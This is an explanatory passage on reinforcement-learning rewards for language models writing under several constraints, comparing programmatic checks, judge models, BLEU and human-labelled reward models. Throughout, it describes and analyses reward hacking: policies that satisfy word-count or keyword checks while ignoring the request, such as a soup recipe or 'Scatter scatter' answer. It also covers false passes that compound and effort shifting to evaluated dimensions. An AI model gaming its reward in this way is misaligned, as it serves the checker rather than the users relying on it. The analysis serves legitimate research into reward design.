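# Automatically computed rewards for text generation under several constraints, compared with human-labelled reward models

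## Requests, constraints and the two kinds of reward

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to change how a language model writes after its initial training on large amounts of text. The model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the response a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. When the text must meet several requirements, developers mostly choose between two kinds of reward. A *computed reward* comes from an automatic procedure, such as a short program that counts words, a comparison with a reference text, the probability that a model assigns to a text, or a second language model that works through a checklist. A *human-labelled reward model* is a neural network that learns from people's choices between responses to predict which of two new responses people would prefer.

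### One prompt, taken apart

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) includes an example prompt with a question and two conditions. The question, who built the first artificial ice rink, is the *request*, the part of a prompt that states the task. The conditions are *constraints*: the answer must include the keys Name, Location and Year, and it must stay under 487 words. The sample response lists John Gamgee, London and 1876, and it passes the automatic check.

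That check only counts words, so a response that names the wrong engineer could pass, and so could a recipe for soup. It therefore helps to distinguish *constraint satisfaction*, which is how far a response meets the stated constraints, from *response quality*, which is how well it answers the request. A policy is *gaming* the reward (many papers call this reward hacking) when training raises the reward but does not improve, or even worsens, what the designers wanted to measure. A crude example would be a policy that learned to answer every request with the same soup recipe.

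*Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2022) defines a constraint as a testable statement about the output, as opposed to a condition on the input, such as the article that a summary has to cover. Its categories include lexical constraints (required words or phrases), format constraints (length, number of sentences) and semantic constraints (topic, sentiment, absence of toxic content). Testing for a required word takes a few lines of code, but testing for politeness takes a reader or a model standing in for one. Zhou and colleagues exclude instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because nobody can say exactly what would count as compliance.

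A request and a constraint can also conflict. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) imagine a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice. A good recipe repeats "the" and probably "mascarpone", so the writer has to compromise on either the recipe or the constraint.

### How a reward changes a policy

The language model under training is the *policy*. One round of training goes roughly as follows:

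1. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt. Each of these samples is a *rollout*.
2. The reward procedure scores every rollout.
3. The algorithm makes the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less probable.
4. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from the model it started as.

"Better" in the third step needs a standard of comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes that standard from the other rollouts for the same prompt. For a group of n rollouts with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the *advantage* of rollout i is

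Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight responses and a program gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If one response passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the passing response gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If four pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight pass, or none does, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that update. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. It also explains why GRPO runs tend to use many samples per prompt: the advantage is entirely a matter of how a response compares with its neighbours. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and Pyatkin and colleagues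 used 16 in their standard set-up.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards within a group, so adding five points to every reward has no effect. In the usual version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a response is rewarded for containing a required keyword, any padding around the keyword gets the same credit as the keyword.

The fourth step usually takes the form of a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtract it from the reward:

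R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the raw reward, π the policy, π₀ the starting model, and β a number that sets the strength of the penalty. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a fully open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used β = 0.05 for its final 8-billion-parameter model and gave a reward of 10 for a pass. If training has made a response 1,000 times more likely than it was under the starting model, the logarithm of that ratio is about 6.9 and the penalty is about 0.35. A pass then still receives about 9.65, though the penalty grows as the policy moves further from the starting model. The original form of GRPO puts the same kind of penalty in the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

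Ziegler and colleagues used this penalty to preserve some variety in the policy's output and to keep the policy in the region where the reward is still valid. In their style experiments, they asked people to judge only the style of a text, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A program that counts words also rewards only one property, so the other qualities of the text have to come from the starting model. If β is zero and the reward only counts words, nothing in the objective favours coherent text. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations do set β to zero. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves the penalty out, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes it.

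Training with an automatic check in place of a reward model is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Lambert and colleagues kept the objective above and replaced r with a function that returns a fixed amount if the response passes and zero if it fails. They optimised it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is older than GRPO and, unlike GRPO, needs a separate "value" network to estimate the expected reward. Pyatkin and colleagues call the method *IF-RLVR* when programs check the constraints in an instruction. If a prompt has several constraints, the method also needs a rule for combining the results of the checks.

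*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) uses no rollouts or separate reward. It trains on a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. For each response, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability at the start of training. It then adjusts the model to make this value larger for the preferred response than for the rejected one. The method works the same way whether people, a judge model (a language model prompted to score or compare responses), or a program chose the preferred responses. Pyatkin and colleagues built pairs in which the preferred response met every constraint and the rejected one broke at least one.

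### How people's choices become a reward

Human labellers usually compare responses, because they are bad at handing out consistent marks. Ziegler and colleagues noticed this in early trials, and had labellers pick the best of four. The commoner design today uses two responses and the Bradley-Terry loss, which Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, write in essentially this form:

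loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

The labeller preferred y₊ to y₋, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The value of σ is the probability the model assigns to the labeller's choice.

In the ice rink example, response A gives the builder, place and year, while response B spends 300 words on the pleasures of skating and never names the builder. The labeller picks A. If the half-trained reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20, so this pair changes the model only a little. Had the labeller picked B, the loss would have been about 1.70, and training would have pushed the two scores towards each other and eventually reversed their order. Both responses are under 487 words, so the word-count check can't separate them. The human label does, but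 it doesn't show whether A won because it was correct, because it was short or because it had the three keys. The reward model has to learn that from thousands of other pairs.

The labels are also noisy. On four-way comparisons of sentiment and of summaries, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers in Ziegler's team agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of the summary comparisons. A reward model that learned from the starting model's text may misjudge the policy's text late in training, which is rather different. For summarisation, Ziegler's team therefore kept collecting labels as the policy changed.

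Computed rewards are the older of the two. From 2015 on, researchers trained translation systems on BLEU and summarisers on ROUGE, scores that measure how many word sequences a text shares with a reference text. The scores went up, but Gârbacea and Mei note that the text often got worse. Some groups were already training systems on human ratings in 2018, and in 2019 Ziegler et al. and Böhm et al. trained reward models on human judgements of summaries, with mixed results, including a good deal of copying. Reward models then became a standard part of training. Computed rewards became prominent again in November 2024, when Lambert et al. named RLVR and applied it to instructions with constraints as well as to mathematics, where others had already used answer checking.

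### IFEval and IFBench

Two benchmarks appear in nearly all the work on checkable constraints. IFEval, by Zhou and colleagues, has 25 constraint types and 541 prompts. The types include required and forbidden keywords, numbers of words, sentences or paragraphs, valid JSON, all capitals, no commas, and a fixed closing phrase. To make the prompts, the team attached one to three constraints to a base prompt, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then edited the results by hand.

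The benchmark reports instruction-level accuracy, the share of all constraints that the responses meet, and prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts on which the response meets every constraint. Each has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring runs the program on the unmodified response, so it can fail a response for trivial reasons. If the prompt requires the ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks prevent a match. Loose scoring tries eight versions of the response, with every combination of keeping or removing the bold and italic markers, the first line (such as "Sure, here it is:") and the last line, and passes the response if any version passes. This causes some false passes, since removing the first line can bring a text that is too long under its word limit. In 2023 GPT-4 met all constraints on 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring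 and 79.3% under loose scoring.

Lambert and colleagues took the constraints for their RLVR prompts from IFEval's list, and others used the same list to produce training data. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that high IFEval scores reflected familiarity with its 25 constraint templates, so they built IFBench to test this. It has 58 new constraint types in seven categories and 300 prompts, which pair the constraints with unreleased requests from real chatbot users. Some constraints are odd, such as writing every Nth word in French, and some are hard, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. When IFBench was released in 2025, many models, including small ones, scored over 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. The team also wrote 29 other constraint types for training.

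IFEval and IFBench both remain in use. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports strict accuracy on each. For constraints that code cannot check, such as style or situation, it uses FollowBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Neither IFEval nor IFBench scores response quality. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, partly addresses this in its own IFEval-style test by giving zero to any response that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, however many constraints it meets. The report does not list fluent text on the wrong subject among these cases.

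### What "annotation-free" means

Papers often describe computed rewards as annotation-free, which is accurate in the narrow sense that nobody labelled the rollouts for training. The reward and the trained model can still depend on human judgement. People wrote IFBench's constraints and checked by hand that each one suited its prompt. The dependence is greater when the reward comes from a judge model. OpenAI helped to establish training on human preferences with InstructGPT in 2022, so when GPT-4o marks a response as helpful, its standard very likely derives in part from the judgements of paid labellers. The same applies to a reference text written by such a model. A purely programmatic check doesn't rely on preference labels, but the policy being trained often does. Most of Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments start from a model that had already been through preference training, which accounts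 for part of its fluency and politeness.

The opposite confusion, assuming that a "preference" reward model learned from human labels, is at least as common. Many public ones learned partly or wholly from labels that other models made. For the preference data in Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random lower-scoring response became the rejected one. Lambert and colleagues also tried four other judge models on a smaller set of 10,000 prompts, and the average benchmark score of the resulting models changed by at most 0.7 points. This suggests that the choice among strong judges matters little, but the comparison included no human judges. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* is even further from human preferences, because its training labels came from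 a rule that checked whether the answer was correct.

To add a quality signal to their constraint checks, Pyatkin and colleagues used the public Tülu 3 reward model, which they called a general preference reward model. That description is roughly right, and the model may well track what people like. But the project that produced it relied on machine labels for its preference data, so results obtained with it are only indirect evidence about human labels. A comparison between computed and "human" rewards therefore has to state whether people or models chose the preferred responses.

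## How a computed reward checks several requirements

A prompt might ask a model to explain why the sky is blue in a response that has at most 60 words, contains "scatter" twice, contains no commas, and ends with "Is there anything else?". To train on this prompt, a developer has to list the requirements, find a way to test each one, and combine the results into the single number the training algorithm needs. A mistake at any stage changes what the policy learns. Even without a mistake, the reward can favour a response that doesn't explain why the sky is blue.

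### Finding the requirements

Requirements are easiest to find when a developer writes them in advance. Zhou and colleagues' IFEval uses templates with blanks, such as "use at most N words" or "end with the phrase P". A script can fill in the blanks, add the result to a request and pass the same values to the checking program, so nothing has to interpret the prompt. However, the resulting list includes only requirements that somebody thought to put in a template, and it omits the request itself. For the sky prompt, a template system lists four requirements but leaves out the request to explain why the sky is blue.

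For *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) sampled 25,000 prompts with existing answers from four public datasets and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct list constraints that each answer already met, such as its style. Language models often misjudge length, so a script wrote the length constraints from the answer's actual length. Impossible combinations are rare because the existing answer meets every constraint unless the model misread it.

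Real users don't write from templates, and their prompts often come without a good answer to work back from. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and turned each into a checklist of yes/no questions. They wanted a response to be acceptable exactly when every answer is yes. The direct way to get such a list is to ask a model for one. Their candidate-based method goes further:

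1. Four small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer the instruction, which yields responses of varying quality.
2. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads these responses and writes a checklist that covers the ways in which they could fail.
3. The larger model also gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.

For the sky prompt, a weak model might claim that the sky reflects the sea. A checklist writer that sees this answer could add "Does the response attribute the colour to scattering in the air?", which tests the request itself. If it saw only the prompt, it would more likely restate the prompt item by item.

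The team compared the two kinds of list on InFoBench, a benchmark of instructions with detailed requirements. On 50 easy prompts that they judged by hand, they preferred the candidate-based list 56% of the time and the direct one 38%. The candidate-based list also won overall when GPT-4o judged all 500 prompts (51.2% to 40.6%). For comprehensiveness, the candidate-based lists scored higher in the hand ratings (82.0 to 74.0) but lower in GPT-4o's (64.8 to 69.2). It is therefore unclear whether the candidate-based method captures more of a prompt's important requirements, although policies trained on its lists did better on two of three benchmarks and equally well on the third.

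In early experiments, even with detailed checklists, the trained policies sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues then added the same item to every checklist, with the full weight of 100. A response satisfies this item if it addresses the request directly, without off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context.

### Checking with programs

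A hand-written program is fast and always gives the same result on the same text, but the programmer must decide what the constraint means. For example, a search for the letters in "scatter" also finds "scattering", while a search for the whole word doesn't, so the programmer must decide whether "scattering" counts. They must also decide whether capitals matter and whether a third use breaks the rule. Suppose the check for the sky prompt ignores capitals and requires the whole word exactly twice.

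Writing such programs by hand limits how many constraint types a training set can have. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, had language models write them. In their pipeline, AutoIF, a model rewrites a small set of handwritten constraints into many more, then writes several checking programs and test cases for each constraint. AutoIF keeps a program only if it runs and gets more than half of the test cases right, and keeps a test case only if more than half of the programs get it right.

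A further filter translates each surviving program back into an instruction. A second model, which classifies whether one sentence contradicts another, compares this instruction with the original. If they contradict, AutoIF drops the original instruction and its program. If a program for "at most 60 words" actually tested for at least 60, the back-translation would expose the mistake. The voting step might miss it, because the same model writes the programs and the test cases and can misread a constraint the same way in both. The voting threshold is also lenient, since a program that gets two out of five test cases wrong survives.

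Viswanathan and colleagues used a cautious prompt instead of test cases. They told the model to write a program only if it was sure that code could test the item exactly. They also told it that a reliable human expert would handle everything else, and that deferring to this expert was the safest choice 95% of the time. In practice, a judge model handled those items. Faulty checks still got through. For an instruction to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the code gave full marks to both a correct translation and a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments.

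Model-written code seems most dependable for simple constraints. Peng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write checks only for length, format and keywords. They inspected the scripts by hand and found almost no errors.

### Checking with a judge or a small classifier

Code can't test whether an explanation is clear or a tone friendly, so many systems give such items to a judge model. In the checklist method, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores a response on each item from 0 to 100, using a prompt that defines scores of 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0. Scores vary between samples, so Viswanathan and colleagues drew 25 and averaged them. If the errors are independent, averaging cuts their standard deviation to a fifth. A judge that overrates confident prose will probably do so in all 25 samples, so averaging doesn't remove that kind of constant bias.

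If an item also has a program, the method converts the program's verdict to 0 or 100 and averages it with the judge's score. The judge gave the correct Spanish translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. The faulty program gave both 100, so the averages are 97.6 and 50. Including the judge's score therefore reduces the program's error on the jumble but doesn't eliminate it.

Grading the training responses is slow. On a machine with eight H100 processors, it took 92 hours with 25 samples and 40 hours with five. Five samples kept most of the benefit, but the trained policies then did worse on constraints about content and situation. The method grades responses before training and uses the scores to choose pairs for DPO. It generates two responses per prompt, keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, and labels the higher-scoring response as preferred. Online training with GRPO would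 have to wait for the judge at every step.

A classifier that reads a response once and outputs a probability is much faster, but it normally needs labelled examples. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, obtained labels from the way they built their prompts. They add constraints one at a time. Suppose that the third prompt in a series asks for an explanation of the blue sky with two constraints, and the fourth adds "write for ten-year-olds". The response to the fourth prompt becomes an example of text that meets the new constraint, and the response to the third becomes an example of text that doesn't. Such labels go by the name of *pseudo-labels*, because nobody has read the text to see whether they are right. For each pair, the training loss is

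loss = −log f(o₊, c) − log(1 − f(o₋, c))

where c is the constraint, o₊ the response written with it, o₋ the response written without it, and f(o, c) the classifier's estimate of the probability that o meets c. That probability later serves as the reward for the constraint, while programs check the constraints that code can handle.

A pseudo-label can be wrong because the model ignored the new constraint or because its earlier response already met it. To see how much this mattered, Ren and colleagues had three students rank five responses to each of 50 prompts. Kendall's tau between these rankings and the order in which the constraints were added was 94.0, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. A classifier trained on human labels was not significantly more accurate than the one trained on pseudo-labels.

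The classifier's rankings still agreed less with human rankings than those of QwQ-32B, a large reasoning model from Alibaba that judged each constraint separately. On another set of 50 prompts with five constraints each, the classifier had a tau of 61.2 with human rankings, against 74.8 for QwQ-32B. The classifier took 0.3 seconds, compared with 37.1 for QwQ-32B. Ren and colleagues' description of their approach as free of external supervision applies only to the labels, because GPT-4o wrote the constraints in the prompts.

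### Overlap with a reference text

An overlap score needs no list of requirements. It compares the response with one or more texts that already answer the prompt well, on the theory that a similar text will be good for similar reasons. BLEU, the best-known of these scores, comes from machine translation, where Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced it. The formula is

BLEU = BP · exp( w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄ )

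BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here p₁ is the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. The weights w₁ to w₄ are usually 1/4 each. BP is the brevity penalty, c is the length of the response, and r is the length of the reference. If there are several references, r is the length of the one closest in length to the response.

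*Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002) explains how two parts of the BLEU formula guard against inflated scores. A word counts at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference, so repeating it beyond that doesn't help. The brevity penalty (BP) lowers the score of a response that is shorter than the reference, so a system can't score well by writing only the few words most likely to match. Suppose the reference is "the sky looks blue because air scatters blue light" and the response is "blue blue blue blue". Without the first rule, p₁ would be perfect, but the reference has "blue" only twice, so p₁ is 0.5. The response has four words and the reference has nine, so BP is exp(−1.25), or about 0.29. No two-word sequence matches, so p₂ and BLEU are both zero.

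The score can also rank a wrong explanation above a correct one. "Air scatters short wavelengths most so the sky looks blue" is correct and scores about 0.31. "The sky looks blue because water scatters blue light" is wrong but scores about 0.60, because it copies all but one word from the reference. Adding references helps with the low scores for correct explanations that are worded differently, since a sequence counts if it occurs in any reference.

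BLEU also treats constraints as a matter of degree. If the reference ends with "Is there anything else?", a response gets credit for those words wherever they appear, and a forbidden comma breaks up a few matching sequences at most. The reference reflects both the request and the constraints, but no single violation makes a response fail.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU directly as the reward in GRPO and produced policies competitive with those trained on a reward model. It applied *smoothing*, which replaces zero matches with a small value so that having no matches at one sequence length doesn't make the whole score zero. Scoring was up to 48 times faster than with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The reward needed no preference labels, but people wrote 45.2% of the reference answers in the data pool, and language models wrote the rest.

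### Merging the results into one number

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the sky prompt. Response A is a good explanation but contains a comma. Response B reads, in full, "Scatter scatter. Is there anything else?" Response C is a good explanation but contains commas and uses "scatter" only once. Response D is also good but meets only the word limit. The advantages below follow the GRPO formula, first with the share of constraints met as the reward, then with a reward of 1 for meeting all four and 0 otherwise.

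| Rollout | At most 60 words | "Scatter" twice | No commas | Ending | Share met | Advantage, mean | Advantage, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | fail | pass | 0.75 | +0.45 | −0.58 |
| B | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 | +1.34 | +1.73 |
| C | pass | fail | fail | pass | 0.50 | −0.45 | −0.58 |
| D | pass | fail | fail | fail | 0.25 | −1.34 | −0.58 |

Under both rules, training makes B more likely than any of the explanations. The all-or-nothing rule penalizes A more, giving it the same advantage as D even though a single comma keeps A from full marks. A weighted sum wouldn't put A ahead of B, because B passes every check and so gets the maximum score with any positive weights. The problem is the list of checks, which includes none that B fails.

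Weights do matter once the list contains such an item. One WildChat user asked for a sentence with the word "dense", and the checklist asked whether the text contained the word (weight 100) and whether it was a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75). The overall score is the weighted average

R = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

where sᵢ is the score on item i and wᵢ its weight. A response that just repeats "dense" might score 100 on the first item and 0 on the second, for an average of about 57. If it also scores 0 on the universal item, the average drops to about 36.

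Multiplying the scores is stricter than averaging them. With pass/fail checks, a product is the same as an all-or-nothing reward, because a single zero makes the whole reward zero. When a classifier or judge gives graded scores, a product gives a higher reward to a response that does moderately well on everything than to one that neglects a requirement. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same mean as two scores of 0.5, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25. The product also shrinks as the number of constraints grows. Ten scores of 0.9 multiply to about 0.35.

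The strict rules have a practical drawback, because complete successes can be rare. If a policy meets each of five constraints half the time, independently, only one response in 32 meets all five. In a group of 16 rollouts, there is then a 60% chance that none succeeds and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The mean avoids this by giving partial credit. Ren and colleagues use the mean, and they also train on easier versions of each prompt, with one constraint, then two, and so on up to five. Without these easier versions, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 4 points lower on IFEval.

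### Scaling each reward before adding

Adding rewards with different ranges can let one of them dominate the sum. If one check returns 0 or 1 and a judge returns anything from 0 to 100, the sum is practically the judge's score. *Decomposer* (2026), on turning symbolic music into programs, describes this problem for GRPO, where a reward that varies a lot between rollouts can dominate the advantage even when the other rewards have substantial weight.

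Information also gets lost when the rewards have the same range. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) considers two rollouts and two pass/fail rewards. In one case, the first rollout passes neither check and the second passes one. In another, the first still passes neither, but the second passes both. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the summed rewards, so the two cases get the same advantages, although passing both checks is the greater success.

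Their remedy is to apply the GRPO formula to each reward separately, using that reward's mean and standard deviation within the group. The method then adds the results, with optional weights, and rescales the totals across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Before this rescaling, the better rollout in the two-check example has an advantage of about 0.71 if it passes one check and 1.41 if it passes both.

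Liu and colleagues also claim a benefit when the sums are all equal, such as when three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. The separate advantages are not zero, but with equal weights they cancel exactly when added, so the policy learns nothing here either. The claim can hold with unequal weights or with more than two rewards.

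For the sky prompt, the method changes very little. All four rollouts meet the word limit, so that check contributes nothing. The other three checks give totals of +1.00 for A, +3.31 for B, −1.00 for C and −3.31 for D. If this group were the whole batch, rescaling would turn these totals into +0.41, +1.35, −0.41 and −1.35, close to the values from the plain mean.

*GDPO* reports experiments on tool use, mathematics and code. Normalising each reward separately beat ordinary GRPO in all three, with up to 6.3% higher accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. The paper did not test writing under several constraints, where the gain may be smaller because the checks usually share a 0-to-1 range.

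In the same experiments, when one objective was much easier than another, the policy often optimized the easier one regardless of the weights. It worked better to give the easier reward only when the harder one reached a set threshold. The same method could withhold credit for meeting constraints from a response that fails a quality test.

### Conflicts and wrong verdicts

Some lists of constraints are impossible to satisfy. If the sky prompt also banned question marks, no response could obey the ban and end with "Is there anything else?". An all-or-nothing reward would then be zero for every rollout, and the policy would simply learn nothing from the prompt. With the mean, the policy would still learn from the prompt, and would tend to drop whichever of the two conflicting constraints was harder to meet.

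A conflict between a constraint and the request is worse, because a programmatic reward checks only the constraint. Dong and colleagues give the example of a request for a news article with a two-word limit. A two-word reply passes, so training would push the policy away from writing the article. To remove such prompts, they had a model rate from 1 to 10 how well each request, constraint and response fitted together, and discarded everything below 8. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent conflicts earlier, by listing constraint types in advance and letting GPT-4o choose suitable ones for each request or propose its own.

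Checks also make mistakes on consistent lists. Viswanathan and colleagues wanted objective checklist items partly because they expected false passes to harm training more than false failures. They support this with a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues on rewards from vision-language models, so the evidence for text is indirect.

GRPO's arithmetic makes it plausible that wrongly passing a response does more harm than wrongly failing one. Suppose that one of eight rollouts meets the constraints and the check wrongly fails it. All eight rewards are then equal, and the policy learns nothing from that group. If none of the eight meets the constraints and the check wrongly passes one, that rollout receives a large advantage as the only apparent success in its group. The policy will write more responses like it, the check will pass those too, and the error will grow. With false failures, the error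 shrinks because the policy produces fewer responses of the kind that the check misjudges.

False failures can still do harm. A judge that always rejected correct but unusual explanations would train the policy to stop producing them. Small error rates also add up when a response must pass every check. If each of five checks independently fails 5% of good responses by mistake, a response that meets all five constraints passes only about 77% of the time.

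### VerIF, a combination of code and a reasoning judge

VerIF, the method of Peng and colleagues, combines most of these choices. They call length, format and keyword constraints *hard* and all others, such as style and content, *soft*. Code checks the hard constraints, and QwQ-32B checks all the soft ones in a single pass. Each check returns 1 if the response meets every constraint in its group and 0 otherwise. The reward is the average of the two scores, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A response gets 0.5 if it meets every constraint in only one of the groups. They also mention multiplying the scores as an option, which would remove the 0.5. The training set has about 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints are soft.

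The decision to check hard constraints with code and soft constraints with QwQ-32B came from a pilot test in which each method had to pick the better of two responses. The test used a benchmark called IFBench, which is unrelated to the IFBench by Pyatkin and colleagues. When the worse response broke hard constraints, code alone was right 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B alone 31.5%. When it broke soft constraints, code was right 13.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 48.1%. Scores far below the 50% expected from guessing presumably mean that ties counted as errors, since a program gives both responses the same score when it detects no difference. Together, the two methods were right on 58.1% of all pairs and wrong or undecided on the rest.

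Peng and colleagues then used GRPO, with 16 rollouts per prompt, to train the version of Tülu 3 that had learned from example responses but had not yet had preference training or RLVR. They also trained it with parts of the reward removed. The IFEval figures are strict prompt-level accuracy. The CFBench benchmark tests a wider range of constraints.

| Reward during training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
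| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for soft | 76.9 | 71.0 |

When only code computed the reward, the policy improved on IFEval, where code can check every constraint, and got worse on CFBench. The prompts in that run still contained soft constraints, but the reward didn't depend on them, so the policy could neglect them without lowering its reward. The choice of judge also mattered. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is more than twice the size of QwQ-32B, but it doesn't reason at length before it answers, and the team suspects that it struggled to check several soft constraints in one pass.

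The reasoning takes a lot of compute. With eight H800 processors reserved for the judge, scoring one batch took about 180 seconds, roughly 80% of each training step. The team therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on about 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts. This smaller judge needed one processor and 120 seconds per batch, and the policy trained with it reached 80.0 on IFEval.

The finished Tülu 3 started from the same model as the VerIF policy, but was trained on about 271,000 preference pairs and then with RLVR. It scored 79.7 on IFEval, almost five points below the VerIF policy. It did better on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests, scoring 39.9, while VerIF raised the starting model from 7.9 to 22.0. Since GPT-4o supplied the ratings for Tülu 3's preference data, part of that lead may be due to different judge models favouring similar answers.

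## What theory predicts when a reward covers only some requirements

In the VerIF experiments, training on programmatic checks alone raised the policy's IFEval score but lowered its CFBench score. Economists had a theory of this kind of shift before language models existed, and AI researchers have since proved two related results about optimising an incomplete score. None of the three theorems is about text, so whether they apply here depends on which of their assumptions hold for text generation.

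### Paying for the measurable part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and an employer pays a bonus at rate a for measured output. If the employer can measure only basic skills, and the worker doesn't mind risk, the best rate is

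a = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's benefit from a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which effort on higher-order thinking raises its own marginal cost. When B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 2, the best bonus is zero if effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5. The best bonus is 2 if effort on one task lowers the marginal cost of the other and the ratio is −0.5.

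In a starker version, a client hires a home contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without those qualities. If the contractor can shift effort freely between them and punctuality, any bonus for punctuality draws all effort away from courtesy and detail, so the best contract is a fixed wage. This result depends on the contractor doing some good work without a bonus.

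A response that ignores the request is worthless to most users, so a reward that covers only constraints resembles the contractor's bonus. The starting model's tendency to answer questions corresponds to the contractor's unpaid effort. However, some constraints compete with content more than others. Under the 60-word limit of the sky prompt, the closing question takes up room that the explanation could use, while avoiding commas takes almost none. Requiring the word "scatter" may even help, since a response that uses it properly probably mentions the right mechanism. The theory therefore predicts that some types of constraint will do more damage than others. Other parts of the theory apply poorly here. A policy, unlike a contractor, does not find effort burdensome, and the equivalent of a fixed wage would be not training on constraints at all.

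*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the argument to AI. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, each with a true weight wᵢ. The reward gives a weight rᵢ only to the dimensions it evaluates. The agent behaves as if the weight were λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for an evaluated dimension and (1 − λ)wᵢ for any other, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward drives behaviour. Suppose there are two dimensions, only one is evaluated, every weight is 1, and quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort put into it. An equal split then gives the highest total quality under the true weights. At λ = 0.5, however, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated dimension, and at λ = 0.8 about 96%.

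Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is structurally inevitable, but I think their proof cannot support that conclusion for a particular training run.

"Too little" effort means less than in the best possible allocation, which can still be more than before training. If the starting model allocated its effort badly, training could improve every dimension without contradicting the theorem. The theoretical model also leaves out tasks that help each other, a possibility Holmstrom and Milgrom allowed for.

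### Attributes that share a limited resource

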